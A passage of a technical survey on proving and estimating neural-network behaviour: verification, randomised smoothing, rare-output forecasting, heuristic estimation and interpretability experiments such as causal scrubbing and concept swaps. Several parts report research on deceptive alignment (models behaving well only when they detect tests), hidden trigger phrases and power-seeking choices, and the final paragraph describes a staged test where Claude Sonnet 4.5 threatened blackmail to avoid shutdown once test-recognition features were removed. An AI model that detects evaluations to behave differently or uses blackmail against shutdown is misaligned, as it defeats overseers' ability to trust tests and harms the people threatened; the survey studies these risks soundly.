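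Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on classifiers for handwritten characters and traffic signs, and on a network that helps steer an aircraft on a taxiway. They report that its explanations were over 30% more faithful than those of existing methods. Like proofs of local robustness, each of these proofs covers only one image, so it can help an engineer examine a particular dangerous confusion but doesn't show how the network will treat other images.

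### Rules and circuits

A proved rule about the units inside a network can cover many inputs at once. Prophecy, a tool from 2019, searches for such rules. It runs a network on many examples and records which ReLU units are active. From these records it learns candidate rules, such as "if units 3 and 8 are active and unit 5 is inactive, the answer is 'turn left'". A verifier then tries to prove that each rule holds for every input that produces its activation pattern.

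This result is stronger than a proved explanation of one image, and it concerns the inside of the network. However, it doesn't establish what the pattern means. The units might respond to an aircraft approaching from the right, or to a mixture of conditions with no simple description. People still have to look at the inputs that match the rule and decide whether they have anything in common. A rule may also cover only a small share of the inputs, and then it provides little assurance about the network as a whole.

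The same approach could apply to circuits. A researcher who credits a circuit C with a task is claiming that the rest of the network hardly matters for it. One can write this claim as a property that a verifier can check:

|f(x) − f_C(x)| ≤ δ for all x in X

Here f_C is the network with everything outside the circuit removed or fixed. In the small network that computes the distance between a and b, the unit ReLU(a − b) alone has this property with δ = 0 if X contains only inputs with a ≥ b. If X includes every a and b between 0 and 1, the circuit's output can differ from the network's by as much as 1, and a verifier would find a counterexample for δ = 0.

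An ablation experiment checks this claim on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof would cover all of X. The proof would take about as much computation as proving global robustness, since the verifier has to analyse the original and reduced networks together. It would also show only where the computation takes place. To show that the unit in the example subtracts b from a and keeps the result if it is positive, someone has to propose that description and prove it separately. This is easy for one unit, but nobody may know how to write such a description for a circuit in a language model.

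## Statistical guarantees and heuristic estimates

None of the proofs described so far covers a language model of the size people use, so developers mostly rely on tests, which can establish an upper limit on how often a model fails.

### What clean tests show

Suppose a model fails on a share p of its inputs. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

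(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the model would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

At 95% confidence, a model that passes 10,000 tests could therefore still fail on up to 0.03% of its inputs, or 300 times a day at a million uses a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests don't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 million clean tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more tests for the same limit, because the limit after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 4.6/n. A single failure in 10,000 tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, or 470 failures a day.

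The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each worded in 100 ways. If the model handles every version of a question the same way, the tests count as only 100, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. The rule also assumes that whoever marks the tests recognises every failure. If the marker misses half of them, the limit doubles.

The most fragile assumption is that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Users find new applications, and attackers search for inputs that the tests missed. The model may also behave differently when tested. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model uses clues to detect whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. Some released models already recognise some tests.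 A model that recognises every test will pass whether or not it is safe in use. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and more tests of the same kind add no evidence.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee of local robustness, even for a network too large for a verifier to handle. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.

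Let pA be a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, and pB an upper limit on the probability of any other. Then g gives the same label to every image within a distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, so R is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from zero to full brightness, or to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

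The guarantee holds because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so f can't label them very differently overall. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For two labels, a shift of distance d can then reduce the share of the top label to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

In the example, the top label keeps at least 63% of the copies after a shift of 1.0, but its share could drop to 47% after a shift of 1.2, which is no longer a majority. The formula holds for any f, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

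Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule gives pA ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R rises only to about 2.0.

The certificate is statistical, with a small chance of error that the user sets in advance. It applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f, which may be as easy to fool as before. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which runs f many times for each image.

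The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on it at full resolution. Each row uses the best noise level for its radius.

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes and research on the method's limits. Gaussian noise suits pixels better than text because it can't be added directly to words.

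### Forecasts from the worst queries

A language model's developer often wants to know whether any of a very large number of queries will produce a dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, try to predict this from a much smaller test. A model that refuses a request may still comply if someone repeats it often enough, so for each query they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every query passes the test, these probabilities can show how close the worst ones came to failing.

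Let p be the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues draw on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and assume that

−ln p = C · n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability p of 0.03% and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1.8%. Then −ln p has fallen from about 8 to about 4. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 14%, and the worst of 100,000 about 37%.

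The main experiments use requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each substance. Most measure the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a key word in it, which takes a single run of the model. The next table compares the method, which fits only the highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all of them. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

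| Forecast | Average error | Average error of simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Jones and colleagues report that the method underestimated this risk 34% of the time, while the simpler method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

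The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the overall chance is 63%.

In a more realistic but smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also predicted how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application. The average error for the worst prompt was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely one.

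These forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where this assumption fails, for example because attackers adapt to the model. The extrapolation can also miss a separate group of queries, such as those containing a secret trigger phrase, if the test included none of them.

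### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument starts from a network's definition, as a proof does, but makes a default assumption wherever the proof would get stuck. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe this assumption for two quantities X and Y. If nobody has found a connection between them, one estimates the average of their product as

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

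Anyone who later finds a connection between quantities that a heuristic estimate treated as independent can revise the estimate. For example, in the small network whose units are ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), with a and b drawn at random, each unit is active half the time. The presumption of independence therefore suggests that both are active a quarter of the time. But a − b and b − a always have opposite signs, so the units are never active together, and noticing this corrects the estimate to zero. Interval bounds that overlook this connection are still true, whereas the first heuristic estimate was wrong.

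Heuristic arguments give up the certainty of proof but can be applied more widely. A compact proof has to allow for the worst combination of small errors, while a heuristic argument rests on the assumption that the errors don't reinforce each other unless someone shows why they would.

Christiano and colleagues, who wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), want to turn such reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would always return a best guess based on whatever arguments people have supplied, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have, such as accepting anything that someone has proved and not changing its answer when an argument is repeated. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect even a good estimator to sometimes get further from the truth after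 receiving a valid argument.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton, also at ARC, tested whether estimates of this kind work on models small enough to check. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input, such as jumbled English words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction.

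To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They then selected 256 tokens with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost never finds an example, so its estimate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare output occurs by sampling from a distribution where it is more common, then correcting for the change. Suppose a token appears for one input in a million. If researchers change the input distribution so that the token appears 10% of the time, and each input that produces it becomes 100,000 times more likely, they count each success as 1/100,000. The estimate is then 0.1/100,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate. One version adjusts each position in the input separately,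 while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by the model's gradients.

The alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final activations on a sample of inputs and splits each activation into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. It assumes that the two are independent and combines every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial samples that would produce the token, so the method doesn't need to find any input that produces it.

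Both types of importance sampling beat the decomposition method, which beat a simple bell-curve estimate. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search for examples, because some searches are hopeless. If a network computed SHA-256, a standard cryptographic scrambling function, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would give a good estimate of that output's probability. Such methods might also help with deceptive alignment. Developers could define a distribution broad enough to give every input that could really occur at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under it.

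The ranking depends heavily on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton used a loss that is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Many methods often gave zero, so Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in real use. They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. Without the correction, importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the decomposition method tended to overestimate, most of all for those tokens.

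Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It first draws samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, then repeatedly keeps those that come closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them. If one sample in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion.

When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition method on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition method could perform better because it tends to overestimate, which is often the better kind of error for assurance. The "true" values are also uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, each is based on about four occurrences and has a standard error of 48%.

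All these experiments use inputs with independent tokens and single-token outputs, whereas developers worry about long answers and actions. Parulekar and Liu say that Angell and colleagues (2026) come closer to those concerns. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful full answer to a fixed prompt. They sample from a version of the model steered towards harm and reweight the results, which takes far fewer samples than ordinary testing.

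### Estimates without running the network

ARC's latest results concern a simpler setting, in which the researchers can prove how well an estimate works on average. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a plain layered network with random weights and Gaussian inputs. They calculate the estimate from the weights, without running the network on any input.

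Their algorithm calculates a description of the distribution of activations at each layer from its description of the layer before. For example, if the sum entering a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the unit's average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sums are again close to Gaussian if the layer is wide. The algorithm tracks means and covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

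Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth and at high enough accuracy, their estimation method's running time grows more slowly than that of sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLUs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which summarises the work, adds that they often took longer than sampling to run, because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

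The advantage was greatest for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. With similar computation, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

The theorem limits the average error over random choices of weights, so the error for a particular network could be larger. More importantly, a trained network's weights aren't random. Training can make specific higher-order patterns important, and the algorithm can't identify which ones to track on its own. The Alignment Research Center suggests supplying it with "advice" about these patterns and updating the advice after every training step, but hasn't yet shown that this works.

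The goal is to match or beat random sampling on any network. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents this "matching sampling principle" as a conjecture. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest, hosted by AIcrowd, to estimate average activations in random networks. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that one entry scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The entry runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, so the improvement did not come from analysing individual networks.

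### Wrong without warning

A sceptic can object that an estimate without a guarantee may be badly wrong without any sign of the error. Christiano and colleagues give a good example themselves. A number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If we presume that whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, the number of pairs x and x + 2 up to N that are both prime is about N/(ln N)². This grows without limit as N increases, so on this presumption there are infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many but haven't proved it.

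The same argument assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the probability accounts only for bad luck, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

This also happens with networks. Parulekar and Liu found that their method severely underestimated some probabilities for random hexadecimal strings, and traced the errors to the distribution they had assumed for the activations. They could detect the errors only by comparing their estimates with billions of samples. They describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification.

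Christiano and colleagues reply that a best guess is more useful than no answer, and that people can revise it when they find a connection it missed. For large models, the practical alternative is usually sampling, which reveals almost nothing about very rare failures. This is a good reason to use heuristic estimates to decide where to look for problems or which of two models to investigate first. It is a weaker reason to release a model because its estimated risk is low, since researchers can check an estimator only where they know the answer, and one that works for probabilities of one in a million may fail for one in a trillion.

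Hidden aims are the hardest case. Suppose training has produced a model that misbehaves only when two unusual features occur together, and that these features are strongly linked in real use. An estimator that assumes they are independent will greatly underestimate the danger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that good estimates for advanced models would catch deceptive alignment during training, even if the model behaved well on every training input. Because the estimate comes from the weights, there would be no test for the model to detect. The estimator would still need to find the link between the features, and someone would have to define a catastrophic output precisely enough for a program to detect it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* treats the detector's imperfections as a separate problem from estimation. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls its research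 agenda "an ambitious bet".

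## Experiments that intervene inside the model to test an explanation

An estimate based on the weights still depends on someone noticing which parts of the network act together. In large models, researchers look for these connections mainly by experiment. They propose an explanation of how the model does a task, change part of the computation while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Each test takes only a few runs, so the approach works on models far too large for a proof.

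### From an explanation to a prediction

The simplest prediction to test is that a task doesn't depend on some part of the model. If an explanation implies that a unit carries no information needed for the task, ablating the unit should leave performance unchanged. Ablating a unit means replacing its activation, commonly with zero, its average value, or its activation on another input picked at random.

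The choice of replacement value can decide the result. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for every input and the next layer subtracts 10. The unit carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero throws the next layer off by 10 and may ruin the answer. Now suppose a unit outputs 1 or −1 equally often and the next layer uses only its absolute value. Replacing the output with its average, 0, gives the next layer a value it never normally receives. Using the unit's activation from another input leaves the answer unchanged in both cases. Chan and colleagues recommend this method, which they call resampling, in *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

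Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a run on a different input, chosen by the experimenter. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the component's activation, then inserts it while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries information about the landmark, and later parts of the model use it.

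Geiger (2025) brings these methods and several others under one theory, causal abstraction. Roughly, a simple algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Suppose part of a network computes y = max(a, b), where a and b come from different components and both equal 5. Setting either one to zero leaves y at 5, but setting both to zero changes y to 0. An experimenter who removes only one component at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that both are unimportant.

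Removing a component can also overstate its contribution. If y = min(a, b) = 5, setting either a or b to 0 reduces the output to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole output.

Resampling only partly solves the problem. In the first example, a borrowed value of 8 for a would raise y to 8 and reveal the dependence, but a borrowed value of 3 would leave y at 5. The experimenter could also remove components in combination, but there are too many combinations to try them all. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 2^144 groups. An explanation helps because it predicts which combinations matter.

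### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the replacements that an explanation permits, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. The Redwood team's main example is a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is. It is right on 99.99% of random strings.

A string is balanced if it contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses (the count check) and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones (the order check). According to the team's explanation, attention heads A and B output the result of the count check and whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, head C outputs the result of the order check, and nothing else contributes directly to the answer.

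With "(())" as the reference string, the test works as follows:

1. For heads A and B, the program picks random strings that get the same result as the reference on the count check and the first parenthesis, such as "())(". It runs the model on them and keeps only the heads' outputs.
2. For head C, it picks a random string that gets the same result on the order check, such as "())".
3. For everything else that feeds into the answer, it uses an unrelated random string.
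4. It combines the borrowed outputs and lets the model finish. The explanation predicts the answer "balanced", because the reference string is balanced.

Both example strings are unbalanced, and the model never processes the reference string. If the model still answers "balanced", this is good evidence that the heads pass on little besides the results of the checks.

The program repeats this 2,000 times and averages the loss. A score of 100% means the loss is as low as the untouched model's, and 0% means it is as high as when the correct answers are shuffled among the strings. The second-to-last row of the table is for a program that ignores the string, and is calculated from the share of balanced strings in the data (26%).

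| What the test assumes | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| A and B only compare the counts, C checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| A and B also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how A and B get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with details of how C gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
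| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Always giving a 26% chance of "balanced" | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls as the explanation becomes more detailed, because each detail allows more replacements. The most detailed version combines activations from up to 51 different strings.

The 72% score is hard to judge, because a program that ignores the string would get 87%. That program would score well because the loss heavily penalises confident errors and the model is almost always confident. On accuracy, the most detailed explanation does better than the program, with 82% against 74%. The explanation therefore captures part of what the model does, but a smaller part than "72% recovered" suggests.

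A co-author of the post later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with some further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Another co-author, evidently Buck Shlegeris, doubted in a comment that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. He added that these results led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability work a few months later.

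The low scores were still useful because they helped the team correct a popular account of induction heads, which help models continue repeated text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", such a head finds the earlier "Durs" and predicts "ley". In a test on a two-layer model, the standard account recovered only 35% of the performance. The team raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could flow through additional paths.

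A wrong explanation can also get a good score. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a head detects. This happened with the parentheses, where the version that left out the first parenthesis scored 88%, which didn't reveal the omission. Leaving out a mechanism that suppresses another mechanism's mistakes can even improve the score on inputs where there are no mistakes to suppress.

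Sampling can also inflate a score. When the team split one head's input into several parts and sampled each part separately, a score rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the score rose because misleading signals from individual strings had partly averaged out, not because the explanation had improved. They propose letting an adversary add details to an explanation wherever this changes the result most, which would bring the test closer to the worst-case ablations of compact proofs.

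### Statistical tests of six published circuits

Causal scrubbing gives a score but no threshold for passing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set thresholds for circuits. They treat a transformer as a graph in which edges carry the output of one component to another, and a circuit as a subset of the edges. Their three strictest tests are:

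- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the performance of the rest of the network should have no statistical relation to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

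They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that a program had built to carry out a known algorithm, so the correct circuit was known. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models.

| Task | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Built from a known algorithm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculating how common a token is | Built from a known algorithm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
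| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two discovered circuits that passed at least one test came from toy models, while both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. The researchers could remove about half the edges of the year circuit and about 20% of the edges of the name circuit without making either noticeably less faithful to the model.

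An easier test showed that these circuits still weren't arbitrary. Shi and colleagues compared each one with random circuits. The two from GPT-2 small reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The circuits from the two small transformers did so only against random circuits up to about 30% of the model's size. Such comparisons help show how often a wrong explanation would pass, but random circuits are easy to beat. The coset explanation of the networks that combine rearrangements was a serious proposal, and it passed ablation experiments on a network where it couldn't be right.

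Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it seems. A circuit passes if the data show no significant deviation, which is more likely when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real deviation.

Their results also cast doubt on a common argument for circuits, that knocking one out damages performance. When they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, such as one with the year 1901 instead of 1973, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. When they used zeros instead, it did not. The size of the damage therefore depends partly on the replacement, so on its own it is weak evidence of a circuit's quality.

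### A patch that works for the wrong reason

To find which direction in a component's activations carries a piece of information, researchers can search for one that changes the model's answer when they patch only the part of the activation that lies along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that this search can find a direction the model doesn't use.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, d and m. Let d be 1 if the sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower and 0 if it mentions the Colosseum, and suppose no later part of the model uses d. A positive m pushes the answer towards "Paris", but m is 0 for both sentences. The activation (d, m) is then (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower sentence and (0, 0) for the Colosseum sentence.

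Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The Eiffel Tower activation has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the Colosseum activation has none. The patched activation is

(0, 0) + (1/√2) · v = (½, ½)

Since m is now ½, the answer moves towards "Paris". The patch has activated a normally dormant pathway, although the experiment seems to have found where the model stores the landmark. Patching either d or m alone has no effect.

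The example suggests comparing the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching everything has none, the direction is suspect. In the example, patching the whole activation gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer. The problem also affects subspaces with more dimensions, and Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this on the task with Mary and John.

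Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others, who develop methods for finding such subspaces, published a reply in 2024. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from the way the earlier team trained and evaluated its method. Their reply bears on how common the problem is, but the arithmetic above shows that it can still occur, so a successful patch along a direction found by searching still needs a check of this kind.

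### Several explanations for one network

A harder problem arises if two rival explanations both pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a program to list and test every candidate explanation. The networks learned Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are either true or false.

The researchers tried two strategies. The first was to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. The second was to start from an algorithm and look for parts of the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. Neither strategy led to a unique explanation in any experiment. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm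 matched different parts of it.

In the example with y = max(a, b), if a and b are equal on every tested input, a circuit containing only a and one containing only b both reproduce the output perfectly. A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit's activation is high only when two earlier units are both high. If high means true, the unit computes "and". If low means true, it computes "or", because its activation is low whenever at least one of the earlier units is low.

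Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since the two readings of that unit describe the same behaviour in different words. The two circuits for max(a, b) are a more serious case because they make different predictions whenever a and b differ. An auditor who relied on one of them would be wrong about some untested inputs. Méloux and colleagues used tiny networks, and it isn't clear how their results carry over to large ones. More varied inputs would rule out more explanations, but a larger network also has far more candidate explanations, and nobody can list them all.

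If several explanations fit the experimental results, researchers need other grounds for choosing among them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take criteria from the philosophy of science. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is about the model itself, refers to parts that really exist in it, gives a step-by-step causal chain, and makes predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that qualify, they give most weight to whether an explanation is simple, predicts new data successfully, and is hard to vary.

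An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E

Suppose a researcher adds an exception to a failing explanation. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe and makes the data 2^5 times more probable, the log-probability of the data rises by 5 bits and the description length by 20, so the explanation gets worse. An exception of the same length that made the data 2^40 times more probable would be worth keeping.

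This makes precise why researchers distrust explanations with many special cases. It doesn't yet settle disputes, because measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. They consider compact proofs promising because these take many of the criteria into account, whereas researchers using current methods often neglect simplicity and general principles. (Jaburi also worked on the compact proofs for the rearrangement networks.)

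### Interventions on large models

Attribution graphs extend this work from hand-picked circuits to current language models. For a single prompt, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

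Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers roughly estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

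Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, test an explanation meant to cover many prompts, which is that the model keeps a small set of concepts in a common format that many of its other processes can read. To find these concepts, they calculate how a small change to the activations at a layer affects the model's current and later outputs, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, such as "spider". They use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can describe.

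Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction that represents it is active in the model's middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along "spider" and along "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6.

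The experiment was repeated on 50 prompts that require one unspoken step. After the swap, the model's first choice became the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for the answers, to test whether the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8". Swapping the animals had its effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This fits "spider" being an intermediate step better than it fits the "spider" direction containing part of the answer.

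They also checked whether other directions would work as well. For 90 prompts, they used a different method to find a representation of the unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-space part, 10–15% of the representation's variance | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the J-space fixed | 6% |

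This is stronger evidence than the successful swaps alone, because it compares the explanation with a rival that involved more of the representation. When the researchers held the J-space fixed, most of the rival's effect disappeared.

The evidence for a shared format is more mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a single swap of France for China that correctly changes the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues say the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may not match how it represents the numbers.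 A swap may therefore fail because the explanation is wrong or because the tool is inaccurate, and this experiment doesn't show which.

A model can also process the same information through different internal pathways for different tasks. When the model was given a Spanish passage and asked to name the language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed its answer on essentially every trial. When it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the swap. A test on one task therefore doesn't establish how the model will use the same information in another.

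In a staged safety test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never resorts to blackmail, but directions for "fake" and "fictional" are active while it reads the emails. When the researchers removed these and related directions, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Removing directions also puts the model in an unusual state, which could contribute to the bad behaviour. Removing unrelated directions of similar strength would help to separate the two explanations. Even so, the result makes the model's good behaviour in the original test less reassuring.

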